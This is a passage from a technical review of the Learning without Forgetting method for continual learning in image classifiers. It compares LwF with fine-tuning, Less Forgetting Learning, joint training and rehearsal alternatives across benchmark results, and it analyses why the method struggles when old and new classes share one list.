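In several experiments, LwF did slightly better than fine-tuning on the new task. This surprised Li and Hoiem, since one would expect the distillation loss to hurt performance on the new task by restricting what the network can learn. They proposed that LwF replace fine-tuning as the standard way to adapt a network, even for people who do not care about the old task.

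| Network, old task → new task | LwF | Fine-tuning | Feature extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet → VOC | 76.1 | 75.8 | 75.6 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet → indoor scenes | 64.5 | 63.7 | 61.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet → birds | 57.7 | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet → digits | 99.3 | 99.3 | 98.5 |
| AlexNet, Places365 → VOC | 70.2 | 70.3 | 68.8 |
| AlexNet, Places365 → indoor scenes | 75.2 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
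| AlexNet, Places365 → birds | 34.8 | 35.8 | 22.5 |
| VGG, ImageNet → indoor scenes | 74.9 | 74.6 | 69.8 |
| VGG, ImageNet → birds | 72.5 | 73.1 | 63.9 |

Li and Hoiem explain this as regularisation, meaning any restriction that stops a network from fitting accidental details of its training images. A network can easily fit such details when it trains on only a few thousand images. They think matching the old outputs preserves the structure the network learned from a much larger dataset more directly than a low learning rate does.

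The explanation is plausible, but the gain itself is doubtful. LwF is ahead of fine-tuning in five rows, level in one and behind in three, and its average lead is 0.2 points. Warm-up had a larger effect. Skipping it raised fine-tuning's accuracy on birds from 57.0% to 59.8%, which is higher than LwF's accuracy with warm-up and close to the 59.9% LwF reached without it. Someone interested only in the birds could therefore have skipped both warm-up and the distillation loss. Indoor scenes are the exception, since LwF kept a one-point lead there when both methods skipped warm-up.

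Other experiments do not support the claim either. Rannen Triki and colleagues found no gain on any of their five task pairs, and LwF scored 5.3 points below fine-tuning when the network learned birds after flowers. In Li and Hoiem's own test on video tracking, replacing fine-tuning with LwF raised the overlap score from 0.373 to 0.383, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.70). Hoiem later co-wrote *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025), which used LwF as a baseline for large multimodal models, which answer questions about images in text. In its experiments, which included the same bird dataset among five new tasks, LwF reliably reduced forgetting but could also reduce what the model learned of the new task.

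LwF was more accurate than feature extraction on the new task for every pair of tasks, but whether the gain justified the loss on the old task depended on the pair. When birds were added to a Places365 network, LwF scored 12.3 points higher on birds and 3.8 points lower on scenes. When VOC was added to an ImageNet network, it scored only 0.5 points higher on VOC and 0.8 points lower on ImageNet, so leaving the old network unchanged was at least as sensible.

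### Less Forgetting Learning

The closest rival in these experiments was Less Forgetting Learning (LFL), which Jung, Ju and colleagues (2016), in *Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed in the same year. It too needs only new data and a copy of the old network. It freezes the old output layer and adds a penalty on changes in the features just below that layer:

L_feature = ½ ‖f_old(x) − f_new(x)‖²

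Here f_old(x) and f_new(x) are the last hidden layer's features for a new image x, before and after the weights change. If those features don't change and the output layer is frozen, the old task's outputs don't change either. But different features can produce the same outputs, so LwF restricts the shared layers less than LFL does.

Li and Hoiem's results fit this difference. LFL scored 0.4 to 2.8 points below LwF on the new task in all nine pairs. On the old task, the two methods were within 0.3 points in six pairs. In the other three, LFL led by 0.7 points on Places365 after the network learned birds, and LwF led on ImageNet by 1.9 points after birds and 2.9 after digits. These comparisons use one setting for each method. When Li and Hoiem varied λ, the weight on the old outputs, LwF could beat LFL on the new task at equal old-task accuracy for one pair, but the methods performed about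 the same on a second pair.

Jung and colleagues addressed a different problem, in which the classes stay the same and only the look of the images changes. They trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits and then on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with a single output layer for both. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the handwritten digits from 99.3% to 59.9%. LFL kept it at 97.4% with a strong penalty and 90.9% with a penalty a quarter as large. The weaker penalty gave higher accuracy on the house numbers, 87.6% compared with 83.8%.

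The following year, the same group compared LFL with a version of LwF that they had modified to work without being given the dataset an image came from. Jung, Ju and colleagues (2017), in *Less-forgetful Learning for Domain Expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, report that LFL had the higher average of old and new accuracy, by 1.3 points on the digits, 0.4 when the images changed from colour to grey, and 1.1 when 50 ImageNet classes changed from normal to unusual brightness.

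So each group found that its own method performed better, though on different problems. Keeping the features fixed probably lowers accuracy only slightly when the new images show the same classes, because a feature that identifies a handwritten 4 should also identify a photographed one. But telling two hundred bird species apart requires distinctions that the old features may not capture.

### Other design choices

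Lowering the learning rate of the shared parameters helped as little on other task pairs as it had when birds were added to ImageNet. At a tenth of the usual rate, fine-tuning lost 0.9 points less on ImageNet after learning indoor scenes, and 0.9 less on Places365 after learning VOC. LwF still did better on both the old and the new tasks. Like the choice of distillation loss, two changes to the network made little difference.

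Li and Hoiem tried giving each task its own copy of the last one or two hidden layers as well as its own output layer. This changed old-task accuracy by at most 0.2 points on three pairs of tasks, although sharing fewer parameters might be expected to protect the old task. New-task accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. The extra copies also take a lot of storage, because most of AlexNet's parameters are in its fully connected layers.

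Rannen Triki and colleagues gained more from separate layers, but they also used a second penalty. They trained a small network on the old data to compress the features that the old task relied on, and then penalised changes in the compressed version. With all the layers below the output shared, this method lost an average of 1.0 point on ImageNet, compared with 1.9 for LwF. With separate fully connected layers, it lost 0.2. However, the small network has to be trained on the old data, so whoever trained the original network must prepare the small one in advance.

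The other change was to add 1,024 units to each of the top three layers. Training only the new weights left accuracy on the old task unchanged, but accuracy on birds reached 54.0%, below LwF's 57.7%. Training the enlarged network with LwF gave 54.4% on ImageNet and 57.0% on birds, slightly below the 54.7% and 57.7% from LwF on the original network.

Li and Hoiem also cut the bird training set to 30%, 10% and 3% of its size. The smallest version had about 180 images for 200 species. LwF still outperformed fine-tuning on both tasks, but its lead tended to shrink with fewer images.

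### Could one set of weights serve both tasks?

Some of LwF's losses might have been unavoidable, if the two tasks conflict over the shared parameters. The joint-training scores help to test this.

A high joint score proves that some setting of the shared parameters suits both tasks, but a low score is weaker evidence that no such setting exists, since training may have failed to find it. Li and Hoiem drew equal numbers of old and new images in each epoch, so the network saw only about 6,000 of ImageNet's million or more images per epoch alongside the bird images. More old images might have given a better result.

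On AlexNet, conflict between the tasks could explain part of the accuracy lost on the old task. After the network learned the bird task, joint training lost 1.7 points on ImageNet and LwF lost 2.3, so conflict may account for up to three quarters of LwF's loss. On Places365, joint training lost 1.5 points and LwF lost 3.8. Conflict can explain very little of the loss after the digit task, where joint training lost 0.1 points and LwF lost 7.3, though both reached the same accuracy on the digits.

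The VGG results are the strongest evidence that suitable shared weights existed. After the bird task was added, joint training scored 68.6% on ImageNet, 0.2 points below the original network, while LwF scored 60.6%. Joint training also did better on birds, at 75.0% compared with 72.5%. Some setting of the same shared parameters therefore beat LwF's on both tasks, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the eight points that LwF lost on ImageNet. When the new task was indoor scenes, joint training finished 2.2 points above the original network on ImageNet, though this may only mean that the original network could have improved with further ImageNet training.

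Furlanello and colleagues found the same thing with two tasks that used identical images of toy vehicles on a turntable. A network similar to AlexNet was trained to classify either the camera position (88 classes) or the vehicle type (10 classes). A network trained on camera positions scored 94% on that task, but only 2% after further training on vehicle types alone. Joint training reached 91% on positions and 85% on types, so the shared layers could support both tasks.

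They then trained the joint network on ImageNet. Without protection, accuracy on camera positions fell to 3%. Distillation on the ImageNet images kept it at 57%, and joint training with the old images and labels kept it at 84%. The last version added the old turntable images to the distillation training, with the old network's predictions in place of their labels. Its accuracy was 90% on camera positions and 41% on ImageNet, compared with 57% and 40% for distillation on ImageNet images alone. Both versions had the same teacher and the same shared parameters, so the 33-point difference on camera positions came from the old images.

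## Whether new images can stand in for old ones

LwF uses no old-task images, so it depends on the second premise, that if the old-task outputs don't change on new images, they change little on old ones. A short calculation shows that this holds when the two kinds of image overlap enough. Li and Hoiem list a bound of this kind as future work.

### A bound based on overlap

Let d(x) be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the old-task outputs for image x have moved. The simplest choice is 1 if the highest-scoring class has changed and 0 if it hasn't, so that the average of d is the share of images with a changed prediction. Write p_old(x) and p_new(x) for the chances of drawing image x from the old task and from the new one. The two averages differ by

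E_old[d] − E_new[d] = Σ_x d(x) (p_old(x) − p_new(x))

This sum is largest when d is 1 on every image that is likelier under the old task and 0 on all the rest. It then equals the total probability by which p_old exceeds p_new, which is called the total variation distance, or TV. Therefore

E_old[d] ≤ E_new[d] + TV

TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no image could come from both. With the simple choice of d, old-task accuracy can fall by at most the left-hand side.

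If training has changed the predicted class for 2% of held-out new images, and the total variation distance (TV) between new and old images is 0.05, then training has changed at most 7% of predictions on old images. If TV is 0.30, the limit is 32%. If TV is 0.98 or above, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative.

Photographs of birds and of scenes are almost certainly in the last group. Given an equal mixture of two kinds of image, the best possible guesser identifies the kind correctly a fraction (1 + TV)/2 of the time. If someone can sort bird close-ups from scenes with 99% accuracy, TV is therefore at least 0.98. Yet LwF lost only 3.8 points on scenes after learning birds, so something other than overlap must have preserved performance on the old task.

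### What shared weights add

The bound allows for any change in the outputs, including one that scrambles them for every kitchen image while leaving them the same for every bird image. Training can't easily produce such a change, because it adjusts weights that the network uses for both kinds of image.

The simplest case is a single layer on top of frozen features. An old class's score is w · h(x), where h(x) is the list of features for image x and w the list of weights. Each gradient step adds multiples of the new images' feature lists to w, so the total change Δw is a weighted sum of those lists. If the score ends up unchanged on every new image, Δw is perpendicular to every one of the lists. A weighted sum of vectors that is perpendicular to all of them can only be zero. The weights are therefore back where they began, and the score is also unchanged on kitchens, even if no kitchen looks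 anything like a bird. (Weight decay, which this ignores, would spoil the result slightly.)

Real networks differ from this case in two ways. Several layers change at once, and their changes can cancel out on birds but not on kitchens. The match on new images is also only approximate, and a small error on birds can be a larger one on kitchens. Suppose a feature for long straight edges has strength 0.1 in a typical bird photograph and 1 in a typical kitchen. If its weight changes by 0.2, the score changes by 0.02 on the bird, which barely affects the distillation loss, and by 0.2 on the kitchen. By this reasoning, new images make good substitutes when they strongly activate the features that the old task relies on, even if no image could belong to both datasets.

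### Seven sources of error

Rannen Triki and colleagues describe the information lost by using new images instead of old ones as a function of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets. They write that LwF has no direct guarantee if the sets are unrelated. In a supplement, they break the problem into parts.

Let F be the layers that compute features and G the layers above them, with F₀ and G₀ for the same layers in the old network. Joint training would compare G(F(x_o)) with the true label y_o for an old image x_o. LwF instead compares G(F(x_n)) with G₀(F₀(x_n)) for a new image x_n. The supplement assumes that no function in the network or the loss can magnify a change in its input by more than some constant factor. The gap between the two losses is then at most

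K₁ ‖F(x_o) − F(x_n)‖ + K₂ ‖y_o − G₀(F₀(x_n))‖

for some constants K₁ and K₂. Rannen Triki and colleagues split these two distances into seven. In the table, r stands for their autoencoder, the small network that compresses the old task's features and then reconstructs them. The first two rows come from the K₂ term and the rest from the K₁ term.

| Distance | What it measures | During new training |
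|---|---|---|
| ‖y_o − G₀(F₀(x_o))‖ | the old network's own errors on the old task | fixed |
| ‖G₀(F₀(x_o)) − G₀(F₀(x_n))‖ | how differently the old network responds to old and new images | fixed |
| ‖F(x_o) − F₀(x_o)‖ | how far the features of old images have moved | changes, but measuring it takes old images |
| ‖F₀(x_o) − r(F₀(x_o))‖ | what the autoencoder loses on old images | fixed |
| ‖r(F₀(x_o)) − r(F₀(x_n))‖ | how far apart old and new images are after reconstruction | fixed |
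| ‖r(F₀(x_n)) − r(F(x_n))‖ | how far the reconstructed features of new images have moved | the method's second penalty keeps it small |
| ‖r(F(x_n)) − F(x_n)‖ | the part of the new images' features that the autoencoder discards | left free for the new task |

The supplement connects the distillation loss with the second row, as a way to reduce the effect of using the wrong images. But that row contains only the old network, so training can't shrink it, as the supplement points out. The temperature is supposed to help, because softening takes weight away from the highest probabilities and so should make the targets depend less on which dataset an image came from. Distillation directly minimises the substitute loss on new images, and the seven distances limit how far that loss can be from the one joint training would use.

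The second premise concerns the third row, the drift of features on old images. Observing this drift requires those images. Rannen Triki and colleagues still had theirs, so they could see the flower features drift away and then partly return.

The decomposition gives a weaker guarantee than the total variation bound in one respect. If the old and new images came from the same source, TV would be zero, but x_o and x_n would still be two different photographs with different features and labels, so most of the distances would remain. The supplement argues that the fifth row is small anyway. For pairs of random-noise inputs to a flower network, the mean squared difference was about 230 between the inputs, 33 between their features and 0.21 after the autoencoder. So the layers shrink distances, but the layers above them may be sensitive to small differences, and noise is a poor model of photographs.

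The decomposition was more useful for choosing what to penalise. On the two pairs that began with flowers, penalising the sixth row reduced the average loss on flowers from 3.6 points with LwF to 2.4.

### Do the old images have to be there?

Furlanello and colleagues thought the old images were needed, at least when the new ones come from a different distribution. Their method, Active Long Term Memory Networks, pairs a frozen network with a flexible copy, an arrangement modeled on the brain's neocortex and hippocampus. As evidence, they reported that distilling with the old turntable images gave accuracy on camera positions 33 points higher than distilling without them. Both networks lost accuracy sharply in the first epochs, and only the one trained with the old images recovered fully.

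Li and Hoiem attribute the difference in results partly to the choice of tasks and partly to their warm-up stage. They started from networks trained on large datasets and added tasks with small ones, which they consider closer to practice, and they say Furlanello and colleagues did the reverse. Furlanello and colleagues' old task was narrow, but calling its dataset small is not quite fair, since they used about 850,000 turntable images.

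The two sets of results are closer than the conclusions suggest. On the turntable task, distillation on ImageNet images alone avoided 61% of the accuracy loss that unprotected training caused. Li and Hoiem's networks avoided 53% to 72%, excluding the handwritten digits. The big difference is that unprotected training lost 88 points on the turntable task and never more than about 18 in Li and Hoiem's experiments. Their reply therefore explains why LwF lost so few points on their task pairs, but it doesn't show that their new images were good substitutes for the old ones.

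In the turntable experiment, Furlanello and colleagues multiplied the old-task loss by 0.1 because larger factors tended to leave the ImageNet training stuck. This low weight may have made distillation look worse, since a higher one might have preserved more of the old-task performance. It can't explain the 33-point difference between the two versions, though, because both used the same factor.

In *Lifelong Learning via Progressive Distillation and Retrospection*, Hou, Pan and colleagues directly compared new images with old ones on task pairs like Li and Hoiem's. They ran LwF on AlexNet as usual, then again with the distillation loss computed on five stored old images per class instead of the new images. The old network supplied the soft targets in both cases.

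| Old task → new task | Original | Distilling on new images | Distilling on a few old images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → birds | 57.4 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| Flowers → birds | 87.1 | 85.1 | 85.2 |
| Flowers → aircraft | 87.1 | 81.7 | 85.1 |

When the old task was flowers and the new one was aircraft, 510 old photographs of flowers worked much better than 6,667 new photographs of aircraft. When the new task was birds, using the new photographs instead of the old ones made almost no difference, perhaps because close-ups of flowers and birds tend to share petals, feathers and foliage. New images can evidently work nearly as well as a small number of old ones, but this depends heavily on which new images are used.

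### Random inputs and generated images

If the new images are poor substitutes for the old ones, one can look for better substitutes. The oldest idea is pseudo-rehearsal, which Robins proposed in 1995. *FearNet* (2017) describes the procedure as creating random input vectors, labeling them with the network, and mixing the labeled vectors into the new training data. LwF does much the same, but with new-task photographs instead of random vectors.

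Later accounts differ on how well it worked. *Pseudorehearsal in value function approximation* (2017) reports that pure noise almost completely eliminated the interference in Robins's experiments. Ans and Rousset, who built a memory model on the idea, describe a significant decrease in interference, and *Continuous learning of spiking networks trained with local rules* (2021) describes the benefit as partial. All three concern small networks. Ans and Rousset compared pseudo-rehearsal with learning the same tasks without it, so their result doesn't show whether noise would work better than new-task inputs.

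It is surprising that noise helps. *Pseudorehearsal in value function approximation* reports Robins's explanation that even a random input produces activity in the deeper layers that is typical of what the network has learned. Frean and Robins later offered a different explanation for single-layer networks. Training on random patterns removes correlations between the inputs, and with many input dimensions this makes the weight updates for different patterns nearly perpendicular. The term g_old · g_new in the formula for one training step is then close to zero, so learning one pattern has little effect on the others.

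Neither mechanism seems to carry over to deep image networks. *Continuous learning of spiking networks trained with local rules* reports that white noise fails in deep convolutional networks because its structure is too unlike that of real images. The paper's experiments instead used patterns of randomly oriented bars, which at least contain edges.

Generated images are an attempt to reproduce the structure of the old ones. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* describes a version by Draelos and colleagues from 2016. After an autoencoder had learned one category of image, they passed that category's images through its encoder and stored statistics of the resulting codes. During later training, they used the statistics and the decoder to produce substitute patterns for each old category. The statistics take far less space than the images, but someone has to collect them while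 the old images are still available, so the method doesn't work for a person who has only downloaded the finished network.

Draelos and colleagues were training the autoencoder itself, so their results don't show how much more of a classifier's accuracy generated images would save than new ones. The turntable experiment suggests a rough ceiling, since real old images made a difference of 33 points there and generated ones are unlikely to do better. Rannen Triki and colleagues also propose using their autoencoders as generators when the new data represent the old badly. Those autoencoders reconstruct features, so they would supply substitute features to the upper layers but no substitute images to the lower ones.

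### Unlabelled images from elsewhere

Real photographs have the right structure, and they don't need labels because the old network supplies the targets. Li and Hoiem suggest keeping a set of unlabelled images to represent earlier tasks. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Unlabeled Data in the Wild* (2019) selects images from a large unlabelled stream according to the confidence of the predictions, then distils on them. Using unlabelled images can take a lot of computation. *Queried Unlabeled Data Improves and Robustifies Class-Incremental Learning* (2022) criticises a 2020 method that, for every addition, trains a separate teacher for the new task and then distils on the full set of roughly one million unlabelled images.

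*Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (Michel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what extra unlabelled images contribute, varying how closely the images resembled the teacher's own data. The researchers used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, grouped into 20 broader categories of five. They split the classes into five groups, numbered 0 to 4, each with one class from every category. Each teacher learned to name the 20 categories from group 0 and one other group. A student then learned from three teachers in turn, using only unlabelled images, and the researchers tested it on groups whose images it had never seen.

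The first teacher knew groups 0 and 1. After distillation on group 0 alone, the student scored 38% on group 1. It scored 45% and 37% on groups 2 and 3, which the teacher had never seen, so it had apparently learned nothing specific to group 1. When the researchers added images from group 4, which the teacher did not know, the score on group 1 rose to 77%, while the scores on groups 2 and 3 reached only 49% and 48%, so the student had learned about group 1 from the teacher through images of other objects.

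The next table gives results after the third teacher, which covered groups 0 and 3. The teachers' best scores on the four groups averaged 96.5%.

| Unlabelled images used | Accuracy on group 3 | Average over groups 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 only | 54.9% | 61.9% |
| Group 0 and group 4 | 84.8% | 71.4% |
| Group 0 and the CUB birds | 71.8% | 67.0% |
| Group 0 and handwritten digits | 58.0% | 59.8% |

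Group 3 is a cleaner measure than the averages, which also reflect what the student had forgotten from the earlier teachers. Images of the same broad categories helped most, birds helped about half as much, and the digits had no detectable effect, with a standard deviation of 16 points across three runs. The added sets also differ in size, so the differences between rows are not due to similarity alone.

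Michel and colleagues attribute the benefit to the teacher's uncertainty. On images like those it was trained on, a teacher is confident, and its outputs contain little beyond the answer. On unfamiliar images, its outputs spread probability over several classes and so contain more of what it has learned. This favors LwF, whose new images are normally unfamiliar to the old network. The experiment is also harder than LwF in another way, because the students started from generic pre-trained weights and had to acquire the teacher's knowledge rather than just keep it.

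How similar the images looked to a person did not reliably predict how useful they would be. In a test with digits, adding handwritten Japanese characters raised the student's peak accuracy on photographed house numbers from about 39% to about 72%, although the gain disappeared with later teachers. In a third test, the shared images were clip art of 345 kinds of object, and adding sketches of the same objects raised average accuracy only from 44.8% to 45.2%. When there is no old data for comparison, Michel and colleagues suggest running the teacher on the candidate images and looking at the entropy of its outputs. In their CIFAR test, the entropies were spread more evenly the less related the images were.

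Evidence from detectors is more limited. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a detector to find drones in thermal video and then trained it on two further datasets. The first had drones of broadly similar sizes to those in the original dataset, and training on it with distillation lowered the score on the original from 67.3 to 64.0 mAP. In the second, 99.8% of the drones were tiny or small and none were large. The baseline trained on it without distillation fell to 6.8 mAP on the original dataset and to zero for large drones. Nguyen and colleagues did not test training on the first dataset without distillation, so the difference could come from the similarity of the images, the distillation or both.

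## Separate tasks or one list of classes

The argument for LwF also needs its third premise, that the scores for old and new classes are not compared with each other. This held in Li and Hoiem's experiments because they always read the output layer for the test image's dataset. Someone who doesn't know what a photograph shows can't pick the layer this way. If the network has to choose among 365 scenes and 200 birds at once, it can score a gull class above the correct beach class, even if the scene probabilities are unchanged.

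### Three settings

*Three scenarios for continual learning* (Van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) classifies problems by the information the network has at test time. One example is split MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks: 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. The network learns the tasks in order and can then be tested in three different ways.

- In task-incremental learning, someone tells the network which pair the digit comes from, and it chooses between the two.
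- In domain-incremental learning, nobody names the pair, but the network only has to say whether the digit is the first or second of its pair. With these pairs, that means even or odd.
- In class-incremental learning, nobody names the pair and the network has to choose among all ten digits.

*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) defines the settings by the function the network has to learn. Let x be the image, c the task it comes from, and y its label within that task. The task-incremental function takes x and c and returns y. The domain-incremental function takes only x and returns y. The class-incremental function takes only x and returns both c and y.

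Jung and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits and house numbers was domain-incremental, since both datasets had the same ten classes.

### LwF on split MNIST

Van de Ven and Tolias used a small network with two hidden layers of 400 units and trained it for 2,000 steps on each task. In the LwF loss on the Nth task, the new labels had a weight of 1/N and the soft targets had a weight of 1 − 1/N. The scores below are average accuracies over all five tasks at the end of training, from 20 runs.

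| | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 87.19% | 59.21% | 19.90% |
| Best of three weight penalties | 99.12% | 65.36% | 20.01% |
| LwF | 99.57% | 71.50% | 23.85% |
| Joint training | 99.66% | 98.42% | 97.94% |

LwF closed 99% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training when the task was known, 31% in the domain-incremental setting and 5% in the class-incremental one. A network that recognised only the last two digits would score about 20% on the class-incremental test, so LwF kept very little of the ability to recognise the first eight.

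The domain-incremental result shows that the old network's targets can conflict with the new labels even when the new task adds no classes, because both tasks use the same two outputs. If the old network mistakes a 2 for a 1, its soft target favours "odd" while the label is "even".

The three weight penalties estimate how much each weight mattered to earlier tasks and discourage changes to the important ones. LwF beat them all in every setting, which van de Ven and Tolias find somewhat striking. Training on 2s and 3s with the old network's soft targets preserved performance on 0s and 1s better than protecting the weights did. All digits have similar strokes, so the new images probably activated many of the features that the old tasks relied on.

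A second experiment removed that similarity. Each of ten tasks used all ten digits but scrambled the pixels in its own way. With the task known, LwF scored 69.84%, well below the 81.79% from fine-tuning, while the weight penalties all scored above 94%. Van de Ven and Tolias suggest that LwF failed because the scrambled images of different tasks were uncorrelated. Their weighting may also have lowered its score, because by the tenth task the soft targets had nine-tenths of the weight, leaving little for the new task.

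### How well LwF can do when the task is known

LwF long had a poor reputation even in the task-incremental setting, at least for more than two tasks. In *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021), Oren and Wolf argued that the networks and training choices other researchers had used with it were to blame. They divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, into 40, with five classes per task. Each change in the table is the average difference between a task's accuracy just after the network learned it and its accuracy at the end.

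| | CIFAR-100, accuracy | Change on earlier tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF, AlexNet-like with dropout | 31.3% | −54.4 | 25.0% | −50.5 |
| LwF, same network without dropout | 75.5% | −3.1 | 66.9% | −2.8 |
| LwF, wide ResNet | 79.4% | −3.7 | 72.6% | −4.5 |
| LwF, wide ResNet with augmentation | 86.6% | −1.5 | 78.6% | −2.1 |
| Joint training, wide ResNet with augmentation | 93.2% | +1.7 | 86.7% | +2.2 |

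Removing dropout made by far the largest difference. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that dropout reduced forgetting, but their networks were trained without distillation. Oren and Wolf explain that dropout weakens LwF's constraint because it randomly selects which weights the distillation loss can protect at each step, regardless of how much the old tasks depend on them.

Wide ResNets, networks in which some connections skip over layers, helped more than deep ones. Even a ResNet with 0.27 million shared parameters slightly outperformed the AlexNet-like network without dropout, which had 6.5 million. Oren and Wolf also used augmentation, training on copies of the images that were randomly shifted, mirrored or changed in colour. They expected this both to reduce overfitting and to narrow the difference between the tasks' images.

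With these changes, LwF beat the strongest rival method by 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 11.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. The rivals did not work well with the wide ResNet, so each used the best network that Oren and Wolf could find for it. Some of LwF's lead may come from this difference in networks. LwF's improvement over its own earlier results does not depend on the rivals, and it is large enough to cast doubt on any comparison that runs LwF on a network with dropout.

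On CIFAR-100, the best version lost only 1.5 points to forgetting but finished 6.6 points below joint training. Most of that gap must come from something other than forgetting, as it did in Hess and colleagues' experiments.

### Why one shared output layer fails

Now put beach, harbour, car park and gull in a single output layer and train on photographs of gulls and other birds. No training image carries an old label. (Object detectors also use one list of classes, but old objects often reappear in their new images.)

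With the ordinary classification loss over all classes, the gradient on each class's score (logit) is its probability minus its target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. Training on a bird photograph therefore raises the labelled bird's score and lowers all the scene scores. The network can reduce its loss by raising the bird scores and lowering the scene scores regardless of what the image shows, for example by changing the output layer's biases.

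The distillation loss doesn't prevent this if it covers only the old classes. Its gradients, (q′_i − p′_i)/T, add up to zero over the old classes, because the q′_i add up to one and so do the p′_i. The loss can raise the score for beach relative to harbour, but it can't raise all the scene scores together. Subtracting the same number from every scene score doesn't change the distillation loss.

Van de Ven and Tolias instead computed the soft targets over all the classes, with a probability of zero for each new class. This resists the shift, but it gives each gull photograph contradictory targets, since the gull probability is 1 in the label and 0 in the soft target.

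In either version, training never compares the beach and gull scores on a photograph of a beach. The gull score is trained only on photographs of birds, so its value on an empty beach is a side effect of what the network learned from them.

### A worked example

Take a photograph of an empty beach, with invented numbers. Training on birds has lowered each of the three scene scores by exactly 3.

| | Beach | Harbour | Car park | Gull |
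|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old network's scores | 4.0 | 1.7 | −0.5 | none |
| New network's scores | 1.0 | −1.3 | −3.5 | 2.0 |
| Old probabilities | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | none |
| New probabilities, scenes only | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | none |
| New probabilities, all four classes | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.71 |

The scene probabilities have not changed at any temperature, so someone who knows that the picture shows a scene still gets the right answer with the same confidence. But when all the classes are in a single list, gull gets the highest score.

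This does not contradict the first premise, because the outputs now include a gull score that the old network never had.

Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, call this tendency to choose recently learned classes task-recency bias. They distinguish it from inter-task confusion, which arises because the network never trains on old and new classes together and so may not learn the features that tell them apart. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to tell 0 from 1 and then 2 from 3. Even if it remembers the first distinction perfectly while learning the second, it gets no practice at telling 1 from 2.

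Hess and colleagues showed a related effect with digits. They trained a small network to sort clean digits into odd and even, then noisy digits into small and large, and tested how well its features could sort noisy digits into odd and even. Joint training gave better features for this than combining copies of the network saved after each task, even though the copies had forgotten nothing. Some useful features apparently develop only when the network trains on both kinds of data together.

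### From iCaRL to recent comparisons

Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016) reported the class-incremental failure in *iCaRL*, within a year of LwF's publication. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 one group of classes at a time and tested it on all the classes seen so far. They compared a version of LwF adapted to a single list of classes with their own method, iCaRL, which uses the same distillation loss but also keeps up to 2,000 old images.

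| New classes per batch | LwF | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.7% | 57.0% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 61.2% |
| 10 | 44.4% | 64.1% |
| 20 | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| 50 | 64.5% | 68.6% |

Each figure is an average over all stages of training, including the early ones with few classes, so it is higher than the final accuracy of a method whose accuracy falls as the list grows. A network trained on all 100 classes at once scored 68.6%.

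After training on ten classes at a time, the fine-tuned network assigned every test image to one of the last ten classes. LwF still recognised older classes but predicted recent ones too often.

Rebuffi and colleagues' output layer gave each class a separate yes-or-no probability, so the probabilities did not have to add up to one. The old outputs were trained only on the old network's targets, and the new labels did not directly lower them. LwF failed anyway, so competition for a fixed total of probability can't be the whole explanation. The new outputs had still never been trained to give old images a low probability. With two classes per batch, each new output had negative examples from only one other class.

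More recent experiments show the same contrast. Van de Ven and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and froze the lower layers, which they had pretrained on similar images.

| | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| LwF | 78.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Joint training | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

LwF fell 53 points between the first and last columns, partly because the network has to choose among 100 classes instead of ten. Joint training fell 29 points for the same reason. LwF still closed 42% of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training in the class-incremental column, much more than on split MNIST. Van de Ven and colleagues report that giving the distillation loss less weight than in an earlier implementation substantially improved LwF on this dataset.

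Chen, Wuerkaixi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without Isolation*, varied the number of tasks. They also used CIFAR-100, with a 32-layer ResNet.

| Number of tasks | LwF, task known | LwF, task unknown | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.6% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 76.0% | 25.8% | 34% |
| 20 | 76.4% | 15.9% | 21% |

If the correct class scores highest on the whole list, it also scores highest within its own task. So if both columns come from the same trained networks, the last column is the share of correct within-task answers that are still correct when every other task's classes are included. With 20 tasks, that share is about one in five. The first column changes little, partly because the choice gets easier as each task shrinks from 20 classes to five.

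A larger network didn't solve the problem. With an 18-layer ResNet, which has far more parameters, LwF scored 81.5% with 20 tasks when the task was known and 16.7% when it wasn't. Oren and Wolf's defence therefore holds for separate tasks but not for a single list of classes.

### Correcting the bias towards recent classes

The simplest correction subtracts a constant from every new class's score. In the worked example, subtracting 2 from the gull score raises the probability of beach to 0.68, so the answer is right again.

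The constant is hard to choose. Held-out new images can't help, because they all belong to new classes, and lowering the new scores can only turn right answers on them into wrong ones. A few old images would be enough to choose it, but LwF has none. An alternative that needs no images is to rescale the output layer's weights for the new classes so that they are as large, on average, as those for the old classes. This assumes that the new scores are too high because their weights are larger.

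Subtracting a constant also can't fix inter-task confusion. Suppose a second photograph, of a gull in flight, scores 1.5 for beach and 2.3 for gull. Classifying the empty beach correctly requires subtracting more than 1.0 from the gull score, but subtracting more than 0.8 misclassifies the flying gull as a beach.

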